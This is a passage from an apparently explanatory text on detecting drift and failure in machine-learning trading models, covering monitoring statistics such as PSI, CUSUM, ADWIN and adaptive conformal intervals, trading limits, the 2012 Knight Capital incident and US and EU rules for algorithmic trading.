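| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Recalculated averages and variances | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained rescaling | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With six years of daily data, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The stronger method's 46.3% on the Nasdaq-100 fund is the clearest warning. Wu and colleagues recommend the lighter method as a default, partly because its forecast losses were significantly lower on both stock funds. They also report a significant improvement for the euro, but under their own definition the sign of that test statistic indicates a worsening.

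Both methods are better suited to covariate shift than to concept drift. Recalculating averages and variances resembles dividing returns by recent volatility, which helped in the previous section's turbulent market but not in the reversing one. Making a forecast more confident without knowing the outcome can even do harm if the relation has changed sign, because it increases confidence in the wrong answer.

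*CAST* (Peng, Khushi and Poon, 2026) replaces retraining with a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate after each new price and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In its simplest form, the filter produces the same fading weights as before. For each share, CAST runs three filters that extend the recent price as a flat line, a straight slope or a curve, and gives more weight to whichever has forecast best lately. These weights can shift quickly because, with a ten-day forecast, a filter with half another's recent squared error gets 32 times its weight.

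In backtests on four stock markets over 15 years, CAST had much smaller falls from peak to trough than competing methods and a good return for its risk. It still has the problem of choosing a window, because Peng and colleagues set the noise and drift levels once for each share, and those levels determine how fast the filter discounts old data. A second part of the system reduces trading when forecasts are uncertain, so the smaller losses may come as much from cautious trading as from adaptation. Running the same trading rule with a periodically retrained model would help to separate the two effects.

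## How to tell that a live model is failing

Falling profit is the most obvious sign that a model has stopped working and needs to be retrained or replaced. But profit varies so much by chance that it can take years to show that a strategy has lost its edge.

### Why profit is a slow alarm

Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio was S and may have fallen to zero. The trader measures the ratio over the next y years and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. The measurement has a standard error of about 1/√y. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold has to be 1.64 standard errors below S. For an 80% chance of catching a real fall to zero, it has to be 0.84 standard errors above zero. Both conditions hold when S equals 2.49 standard errors, which gives

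years needed = (2.49 / S)²

| Old Sharpe ratio | Time to detect a fall to zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years |
| 1 | 6.2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 10 | 16 trading days |

Only the size of the fall matters, so a drop from 2 to 1 also takes 6.2 years to detect.

The formula assumes that returns are independent and roughly normal, and that the trader runs one planned test on data entirely from after the fall. In practice, losses cluster and the trader doesn't know when the edge disappeared. If half the test period comes from before the fall, the earlier gains mask the later losses. Retesting every month catches some failures sooner but raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

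A developer can get earlier warnings from the steps that come before profit: the incoming data, the model's inputs, its forecasts and its fills.

### Data quality and changed inputs

Checks on the incoming data are the fastest. They can look for missing messages, prices that have stopped updating, a best bid above the best ask, or a value in the wrong unit. Because they don't have to wait for outcome labels, they can detect a broken feed within seconds. However, they cannot detect a change in the market if the data are still valid.

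Data checks can also miss a change in a component the firm does not control. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose news-trading model uses another company's language model to turn text into numbers. If the supplier upgrades that model, the fund's returns can change without triggering any alert, because no single part is broken. The fund could detect such a change by sending the same test headlines to the supplier every day and checking whether the numbers change.

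Comparing each input's live distribution with its distribution in the training data can reveal subtler changes. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the values into bins and adds up a term for each bin:

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of training data in the bin and q is the share of live data. Suppose four bins each held 25% of the training data and now hold 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the live data. The four terms are 0.051, 0.011, 0 and 0.071, so the PSI is 0.13. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, under which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

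The rule ignores sample size. Random variation makes the PSI positive even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give its approximate distribution in that case as (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the two sample sizes and B is the number of bins. With ten bins and a very large training sample, the values are:

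| Live observations | Average PSI with no change | Level exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

With 50 observations a day, a population stability index (PSI) threshold of 0.1 would raise false alarms on most days. With 1,000, a PSI of 0.05 is strong evidence of a change, but it falls below that rule-of-thumb threshold. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in each sample. With 200 in each, the PSI detected the change in their simulation only 32% of the time.

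In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset of adults' incomes, with no drift. At a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 observations a day, 29 days with 100, about 12 with 150 and fewer than two with 200. For 14 independent inputs, the chi-square formula would predict alarms on only about seven of the 30 days with 100 observations a day. Nearly empty bins may explain the excess, since the formula needs at least five expected observations in each bin.

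Input checks also work before outcomes are known. They catch covariate shift and many data errors but can miss concept drift entirely, as they would in the reversing market described earlier.

An input can also change without harming the model. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari compared earlier and later transactions in a fraud dataset of 590,000 using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Of 428 inputs, 190 had shifted at a significance level of 0.001, where chance alone would produce less than one. Yet the model's performance did not consistently get worse.

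The size of the dataset helps explain the result. If the test used every transaction, a gap of about half a percentage point between the two distributions would have counted as a shift. A statistically significant change is unlikely to be chance, but it may be small or in an input the model doesn't depend on. Fraud data differ from market data, but a trading firm with millions of order-book messages would have the same problem. It could set a minimum size for a change as well as a significance level, and focus on the inputs that most affect the model's forecasts.

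### Hundreds of tests a day

If a firm tests 500 independent inputs every day at the 1% level, it should expect five false alarms a day, or about 1,260 a year. Fewer than one day in 100 would pass without a false alarm. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

Many real inputs depend on the same prices, so they are not independent and their false alarms come in groups. The average is still five a day, but a firm might see none for two weeks and then 50 on one day, which looks much more like a real failure.

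The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 500 inputs, each test then uses a level of 0.002%, and the firm can expect about one false alarm every 100 days. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of catching a shift in one input's average, a one-sided test needs about 2.4 times as much data as it would without the correction. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The detailed results do not support this, because the figures for all three tests that used the correction are identical with and without it.

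Repeating a single test causes the same problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data each day, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that an ordinary test is invalid if a monitoring program applies it to every new block of data, and reports that in borderline cases this produced confident but nearly random alarms. Methods designed for continuous monitoring set the false-alarm rate for the whole process.

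### Forecasts against outcomes

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most direct way to detect concept drift. If a model gives 400 forecasts of a 60% chance of a rise, about 240 rises should follow, with a standard error of about 10. A count of 215 would be a clear warning. A model with no skill can still pass this check by always forecasting the long-run frequency of rises, so the developer also needs a measure of skill, such as the log loss used in the shadow trials.

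For models that rank shares, the usual measure is the information coefficient, the correlation between forecast and actual returns. *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (Zhang, Guo and Cao, 2020) reports that the coefficient is usually close to zero for a realistic model and often varies widely. Suppose it averages 0.05 for a monthly forecast of 500 shares. If the shares moved independently, a fall in the average to zero would take about five months to detect at the same error rates as before. If the coefficient varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.1, detection takes about two years.

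Label delay, the wait until a forecast's outcome is known, limits all these comparisons. For example, a model that predicts 20-day returns produces only about 12 separate outcomes a year. The developer can instead compare each forecast with the next day's return, which gives an earlier but noisier signal.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way to monitor such a measure continuously. It adds up small disappointments that would not be alarming individually:

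new sum = max(0, old sum + reading − k)

Each reading is, for example, the day's average log loss minus its normal level, divided by its normal standard deviation. The program subtracts an allowance k so that ordinary variation does not accumulate, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best k as half the shift the user wants to detect, so a shift of one standard deviation calls for 0.5. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate. In this invented series, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, the model starts to fail on day 5:

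| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no reading reached two standard deviations. If readings are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 days and detect a shift of one standard deviation in about eight days on average.

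Most market models lose only a little accuracy when they fail, which makes the failure slow to detect. If accuracy drops from 56% to 50%, the average hit-or-miss result shifts by only about 0.12 standard deviations. A CUSUM that allows one false alarm in 2,500 forecasts then needs about 300 forecasts on average to detect the drop, which is more than a year of daily forecasts.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not need to know the normal level or the size of the change. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe how it works:

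1. It keeps a window of recent readings, such as 1 for each wrong forecast and 0 for each right one.
2. After a new reading, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part.
3. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops the older part.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the whole window, which grows for as long as the data look stable.

With W readings in the window, n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer one, the threshold is

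threshold = √[ln(4W/δ) / (2m)], where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Bifet and Gavaldà print m as twice this value, which makes the threshold 29% lower than the inequality behind the method supports, so the smaller value is used here.

With δ = 0.002 and 500 forecasts on each side of a change, ADWIN raises an alarm only if the error rate rises by at least 17 percentage points. Detecting a rise of six points takes about 4,600 forecasts on each side, which is 18 years of daily forecasts before the change and another 18 after it. ADWIN needs far more data than CUSUM because it relies on so few assumptions.

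Drift detectors' results vary with the data and the software. ADWIN reacted too rarely to gradual change in Dasari's main experiment, but on the fraud data, where 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, it used all its permitted retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), ADWIN detected more of the true changes than any other detector and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley, a version of CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but was slower.

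A rise in errors doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In *What Changed?*, error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, even at settings that gave no false alarms on stable data. This can happen when more inputs fall in a range where the model was always inaccurate. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors addresses whether a change occurred, not what to do next, so an alarm should lead to an investigation before any retraining.

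### Fills and profit

A firm can monitor execution by recording, for each order, the delay, whether the order filled, the difference between the fill price and the mid-price at the time of the decision, and the price move just after the fill. These records reveal slow connections, wider spreads and growing adverse selection, but they do not show whether the forecast was right. The last of these measurements is ready seconds after the fill, so label delay is hardly a problem.

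Execution records can reveal a loss from higher trading costs much sooner than profit can. Suppose costs rise by 1 basis point per trade. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 basis points, a test with the same error rates as before needs about 620 trades to detect the rise. The profit on a trade also includes the market's movement, so its standard deviation might be 50 basis points, and the same test on profit needs about 15,500 trades. A system that makes 200 independent trades a day would take about three days to collect enough trades for the cost test and about 77 days for the profit test.

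Profit is still worth monitoring because it reflects failures that no other check covers, such as rising borrowing fees or a position-sizing rule that takes the largest positions when the forecast is worst. A fall in profit is little help in finding the cause, though. Valuing open positions daily gives a profit figure before a 20-day forecast matures, but that figure is still noisy.

Monitoring profit with CUSUM can reveal a failing model sooner. Yashchin and co-authors found that CUSUM can show in 40 months that a fund has stopped beating its benchmark, a judgement that people often claim takes 40 years. The tests behind these two figures are not equally strict. If the fund's excess return was half its standard deviation, a standard approximation suggests that a CUSUM with an average delay of 40 months would raise a false alarm about every seven years on a fund that was still doing well.

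If a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to zero, a CUSUM that allows one false alarm per decade takes about 2.4 years on average to detect the fall. The planned test takes 6.2 years, but its chance of a false alarm is 5%, compared with about 46% for the CUSUM over the same period. The CUSUM may therefore suit a firm that can investigate alarms cheaply better than one that would close the strategy at the first alarm.

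### Detectors tested on market data

Most tests of drift detectors use other kinds of data. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, came closer to markets by using the artificial price generator of Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues. They compared a forest that updates after every outcome and replaces trees that stop working with one that has no such mechanism for replacing trees. The table shows how many of 1,080 simulated changes each detector found:

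| Model | Page–Hinkley | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Forest that replaces failing trees | 0 | 1,063 |
| Forest without replacement | 913 | 959 |

Page–Hinkley failed with the self-repairing forest because the forest recovered before enough errors accumulated to trigger an alarm. A larger change can therefore be harder to detect. In a separate simulation, a CUSUM with a medium threshold detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points.

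A missed alarm matters less if the model has really recovered. But the firm would not learn that the market had changed, which it might need to know for its position sizes and its other models.

These results may not carry over to live trading. In the artificial price data, the models made no errors before a change, whereas a useful market model may be wrong 45% of the time. On one real-world benchmark where errors were common, Page–Hinkley instead raised too many alarms, with 86 for a single change when it monitored the self-repairing forest. Minato and colleagues found that, for a CUSUM monitoring this forest, no threshold both limited false alarms and reliably caught a rise in errors of less than 12 percentage points, and a fall in accuracy from 56% to 50% is a rise of only 6 points.

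Aldridge and Krawciw propose tracking the covariance between the costs a model faces and the decisions it makes. A firm can calculate this without access to the model's weights, which is useful when another company supplies the model. However, Aldridge and Krawciw tested the method only on synthetic data.

*A novel drift detection algorithm for machine learning in trading*, a tutorial by Gonzáles Tanaka published by a company that sells trading courses, describes a method that fits a two-regime model to a forecaster's recent errors and retrains the forecaster when the errors switch regime. In a backtest on real Microsoft share prices from 2019 to 2025, this method gave a higher Sharpe ratio than retraining every day or holding the shares, although holding had the highest return.

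This is weak evidence for the detector. The test covers one share, and the description has no mention of trading costs. The detector-based strategy also retrained on the latest 500 days, while the daily strategy used 1,000, so the shorter window may explain the difference. A fairer test would use the same window for both and add a third strategy that retrains as often as the detector-based one, but on random dates.

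### Intervals that adapt to recent errors

A forecast can also come with an interval that should contain the outcome, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from past errors. If 90% of recent errors were smaller than 3 percentage points, the interval extends 3 points on either side of the forecast. This works as long as new errors resemble past ones, but drift can make them differ.

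Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome:

next αₜ = current αₜ + γ × (α − miss)

α is the target miss rate, here 0.1, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past error sizes. With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès chose, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine hits, and the miss rate tends towards 10%. Label delay postpones each adjustment until the outcome arrives.

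Gibbs and Candès prove that after T outcomes, however the data behave,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. If it is 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 trading days, about four years, the formula guarantees only that the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target. A guarantee of one percentage point takes 72 years. The method usually does much better than this worst case. The proof works for any data because αₜ can fall below zero, at which point the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss.

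Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the squared daily returns of individual shares, a rough measure of volatility, using forecasts from a standard volatility model refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days. With a fixed αₜ, the share of outcomes inside the interval, averaged over two years at a time, sometimes moved far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it stayed within the range that chance would produce. Of the 12 shares they examined, they showed four on which the fixed method clearly failed, and they reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

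A two-year average can hide a model's failure during a crisis. Over 500 trading days, a 90% prediction interval should miss about 50 times. If it misses on all 20 days of a crash and on 30 of the other 480 days, its average coverage is still exactly 90%.

The method can also be slow to react. If every error in the crash were larger than any in the preceding 1,250 days, then with the settings above the interval would miss about 19 days in a row before it became wide enough to include such errors. A step size of 0.05 would make the interval infinite after three misses, but in ordinary markets the interval would keep switching between very wide and very narrow. The update also counts an outcome just outside the interval the same as one that ruins the fund.

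Later work addresses some of these problems. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, describes a method that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked best recently. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists further extensions of the 2021 method and describes that method's guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

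A trader can reduce positions as the interval widens and treat a steadily falling αₜ as a sign that past errors no longer describe current ones. But the interval starts to widen only after the first miss, so the trader still needs a position small enough to withstand that miss.

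## Limits, shutdown and the rules for live systems

A firm may need months or years of results to establish that a model has stopped working, and the model usually keeps trading in the meantime. Trading limits cap the loss during that time. They apply to orders, positions and money, so they work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the model.

### Limits that need no diagnosis

The simplest limits check each order before it leaves the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which regulators call RTS 6, requires several of these checks for algorithmic trading. Price collars block orders priced outside set bounds, and separate limits cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages the firm sends.

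| Control | Where it sits | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | On each order, just before it leaves the firm | Many ordinary orders that add up to a mistake |
| Message-rate limit | On all outgoing messages over a short period | A slow stream of bad trades |
| Position limit | On fills plus open orders, before the next order leaves | Repeated losses on small positions |
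| Loss limit | On the running profit and loss | A price jump before the position closes |
| Kill switch | On the firm's connection to each exchange | Losses on positions the firm already holds |
| Small-scale release | On a new model's size and markets | Problems that appear only at full size or after the market changes |

A position limit has to count open orders as well as fills. Suppose a model may hold up to $10 million of a stock, already holds $9 million and has four buy orders of $1 million each waiting in the book. A check based only on fills would allow another $1 million order. If all five orders then fill, the position reaches $14 million.

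Message limits can interfere with a shutdown. Under RTS 6, they cover cancellations as well as new orders, so a program that has reached its limit may be unable to cancel the orders it has just sent. A firm can avoid this by reserving capacity for cancellations and running the kill switch separately from the trading program.

A trading system often splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, each well within the limits. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore calls for a check on the running total of child orders, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot keep buying. ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn them at a lower threshold.

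A loss limit can close a good strategy after a run of bad luck. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, and position sizes stay the same, the chance that a profitable strategy ever falls a given amount below its starting value is about

chance = exp(−2 × Sharpe ratio × loss limit / volatility)

The table applies this to a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and annual volatility of 10%. The last column gives the median time that a strategy with the same volatility but no edge would take to reach the limit.

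| Loss limit | Chance that the good strategy ever reaches it | Median time for the worthless strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 7 months |
| 10% | 14% | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 2% | 8.8 years |

A loss limit is better at capping losses than at identifying bad models. A 5% limit would shut down more than a third of good strategies, and a 20% limit could let a worthless one trade for most of a decade.

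Before an algorithm goes live, RTS 6 requires the firm to limit the number of instruments it trades, its orders, its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. A small release can expose software errors with little money at risk, but it provides little evidence of market impact at full size.

If the release goes badly, the firm can roll back to the previous version. This is safe only if the old version still works with everything that has changed around it.

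### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure.

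The router split parent orders into child orders. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares filled and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the installation.

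On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares already filled. The staged release had not exposed the fault, presumably because orders with the flag did not arrive until the exchange's programme began.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

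Knight had limits, but none stopped the router. Its price collar was set 9.5% away from the market price and did not apply to orders received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to order entry.

Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

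By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading, although some of the loss probably came later, when Knight disposed of the positions. Its orders also had a large effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

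The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders, it would have taken effect within about a second. A $2 million position that lost the same 7% as the actual positions would have cost Knight about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent.

This was a deployment failure rather than a model error, but a learned model could fail in the same way. A firm has to install the model's weights, feature code and input scaling on every server, and new weights combined with old scaling may rapidly produce meaningless outputs. A simple program can check before the market opens that all servers have identical files.

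Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate quotes on Monday morning. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that system without broadly considering whether others could also send erroneous orders. It also had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data, which would mislead a learned model just as badly.

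Knight Capital's failure would have been easier to detect automatically than drift. A program that compared the shares entering the router with those leaving it could have caught the error almost at once. A model that has become unprofitable through drift still sends orders of normal size at normal prices, so the loss limit may be the only control that stops it.

### Shrink, hold, hedge or close

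A kill switch could have stopped Knight's orders but would not have removed the positions the firm already held. The kill function that RTS 6 requires covers only unexecuted orders. A separate article requires plans for managing open positions and for shutting down without disrupting the market. After an alarm, a firm can reduce, hold, hedge or close its positions.

Suppose the firm holds $20 million of the share from the earlier impact example, which has 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading. With an impact constant of 1, selling everything costs about 19 basis points, or $38,000. Selling half costs $13,000, so the firm removes half the risk for about a third of the cost. If it keeps the whole position for another day, a typical gain or loss is $400,000.

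Shrinking the position suits a drift alarm, which may well be false. If the model turns out to be sound, the firm still has half its position and can rebuild the rest. Closing the position makes more sense after a malfunction, when the firm never intended to hold the shares, but selling quickly is expensive in a turbulent market. If volatility triples and trading volume falls to a third, selling the whole position costs about $196,000.

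Holding means sending no new orders but keeping the existing positions. It can be reasonable when a data feed fails and the model chose its positions before the failure. The longer the outage lasts, the less those positions reflect current information, so the firm needs a time limit on holding as well.

Hedging reduces risk without selling the shares. For example, a fund that owns many US stocks can sell index futures, a position that gains value if the whole market falls. This kind of hedge would have helped Knight less, because its purchases and short sales nearly balanced. Hedging the net $350 million would have left the firm exposed to price changes in 154 individual stocks.

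An action that protects one firm can do damage if many firms take it together. If ten firms each sell $20 million of the same asset on the same day, the combined order is $200 million. If the square-root rule applies to that total, the average cost rises from 19 to about 60 basis points. The funds that sold together in August 2007 faced the same problem.

Shutdown rules can make market stress worse if many market-making models switch off at similar levels of volatility, because their buy and sell orders then disappear just when other traders need them. RTS 6 requires algorithms to keep working effectively in stressed markets and to allow switching off where necessary, and these two requirements can conflict.

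The regulation also requires yearly stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These test each firm's own systems, so they cannot show what happens when many firms stop together. A firm can add less to that problem by withdrawing from the market in steps, unless its losses are growing too fast to wait.

### Whether a person should approve trades

A human reviewer may have information the model lacks, such as that a company has just announced a takeover or that yesterday's data were faulty. For a portfolio that changes once a day, a delay of a few minutes for review is acceptable.

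A person cannot approve every order from a fast system. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 executions a second. Even at a manageable pace, a reviewer has to find rare errors among many sound orders. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty, and the reviewer rejects 90% of the faulty orders and 1% of the sound ones. Only about 8% of the rejected orders are then faulty, and after so many false alarms the reviewer may start approving nearly everything.

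In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026), Alexander reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had questioned the value of keeping a person in the decision process and suggested that overall accountability matters more. The FSB coordinates financial regulation between countries, and its recommendations do not bind firms directly.

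Human approval does not exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. According to ESMA, trading is still algorithmic if a computer sets an order's price, timing, size or another parameter, even if a trader has to authorise the order before it is sent.

Knight's experience supports human checks when software is installed, but not during live trading. Staff watching a screen did not stop the losses, and their attempted repair made the problem worse. But the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

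RTS 6 requires human decisions at similar points. A designated person has to authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update. If a strategy repeats its trades more than a set number of times, the system has to disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The risk function has to check any exception for a blocked order, and another person has to authorise it. These decisions are rare enough to allow some thought, but waiting for approval to stop trading can be expensive, so automatic limits should be able to stop it without approval.

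### Trading rules in the US and Europe

In the US, rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. It covers their customers' orders as well as their own, so a hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection is subject to that broker's controls. According to the SEC's summary of the rule, the broker must have automated controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

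Knight's chief executive had certified in writing only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss.

RTS 6 is more detailed. It requires firms to test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before deploying or substantially updating it. They must also monitor live trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds, so alerts cannot replace automatic blocks.

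Every year, the firm's risk managers write a validation report on its algorithms, controls and emergency plans. Senior management approves the report, and internal auditors review it if the firm has them. The testing rules don't cover algorithms that only recommend trades for people to carry out manually. The UK's version of these rules appears in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

RTS 6 does not mention machine learning, so ESMA has explained in a briefing how it might apply. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. For example, if each weekly update increases a model's positions by 1%, they are 68% larger after a year. A firm can detect the accumulated change by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one as well as with the previous week's.

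The briefing is not binding. ESMA also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is reviewed every year.

### Guidance on AI and models

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in the use of AI on 19 October 2026. They cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Governance and accountability, and operational resilience, are the most relevant to a firm that trades with its own money. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its programmes for testing AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the examples apply existing rules and that the FCA does not plan AI-specific ones.

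*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect stricter supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. Rundle objects that the FCA's publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The findings cover AI across financial services, so they do not show how common the problems are in trading models.

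US banking regulators deal with drift more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when markets, products or data change. If performance deteriorates, the bank may need to adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. The guidance also recommends independent experts with enough authority to force a change.

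Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, the Federal Reserve suggests measures such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A trading desk could give a new model a small position limit until it has made enough live forecasts for the desk to judge its performance.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a bank's order-book network, but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language-model trading agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative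 and agentic AI.

### Drift and malfunction in the rules

The binding rules were mostly designed for trading that goes visibly wrong:

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Malfunction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule 15c3-5 | Yes | Blocks erroneous orders and orders above preset limits | No direct requirement |
| RTS 6 | Yes | Testing, order limits, kill function and real-time alerts | Only indirectly, through yearly validation and tests for stressed markets |
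| ESMA briefing | No | Hard blocks and checks on total child orders | Covers changes to the model through retraining, more than changes in the market |
| US bank guidance | No | Testing and validation before use | Monitoring for changed conditions, then adjustment or rebuilding |

A model whose accuracy falls from 56% to 50% could therefore keep trading without breaching a US or EU order limit. The yearly validation under RTS 6 might be the first required review of the model. Even then, a year of daily forecasts would not be quite enough to confirm the drop. The firm has to decide for itself how much evidence of drift justifies reducing the model's positions.

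## What live tests have shown

When people commit to a model before the outcomes exist, they cannot use hindsight to improve its results. These tests differ in how much of trading they include. Forecasting contests test only predictions, not costs, fills or position sizes. Simulated trading on new prices adds positions and sometimes estimated costs, but all fills are still assumed. Real-money tests include actual fills and fees, though the accounts are usually too small to move prices and the tests are often short.

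### Forecasts scored on later data

Jane Street, a firm that trades thousands of products a day on more than 200 venues, supplied data from its own production systems for a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. It disguised both the inputs and the outcomes, and entrants had to predict one of the outcomes. A course handout from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, gives 13 January 2025 as the deadline for entries and a weighted R² as the measure of success:

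score = 1 − weighted sum of squared errors / weighted sum of squared outcomes

A model scores 0 if it always predicts zero and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The contest ended on 12 July 2025, according to CLIST, a site that collects contest results, so the final ranking used about six months of data that did not exist at the deadline. The seventh-place entry scored 0.01.

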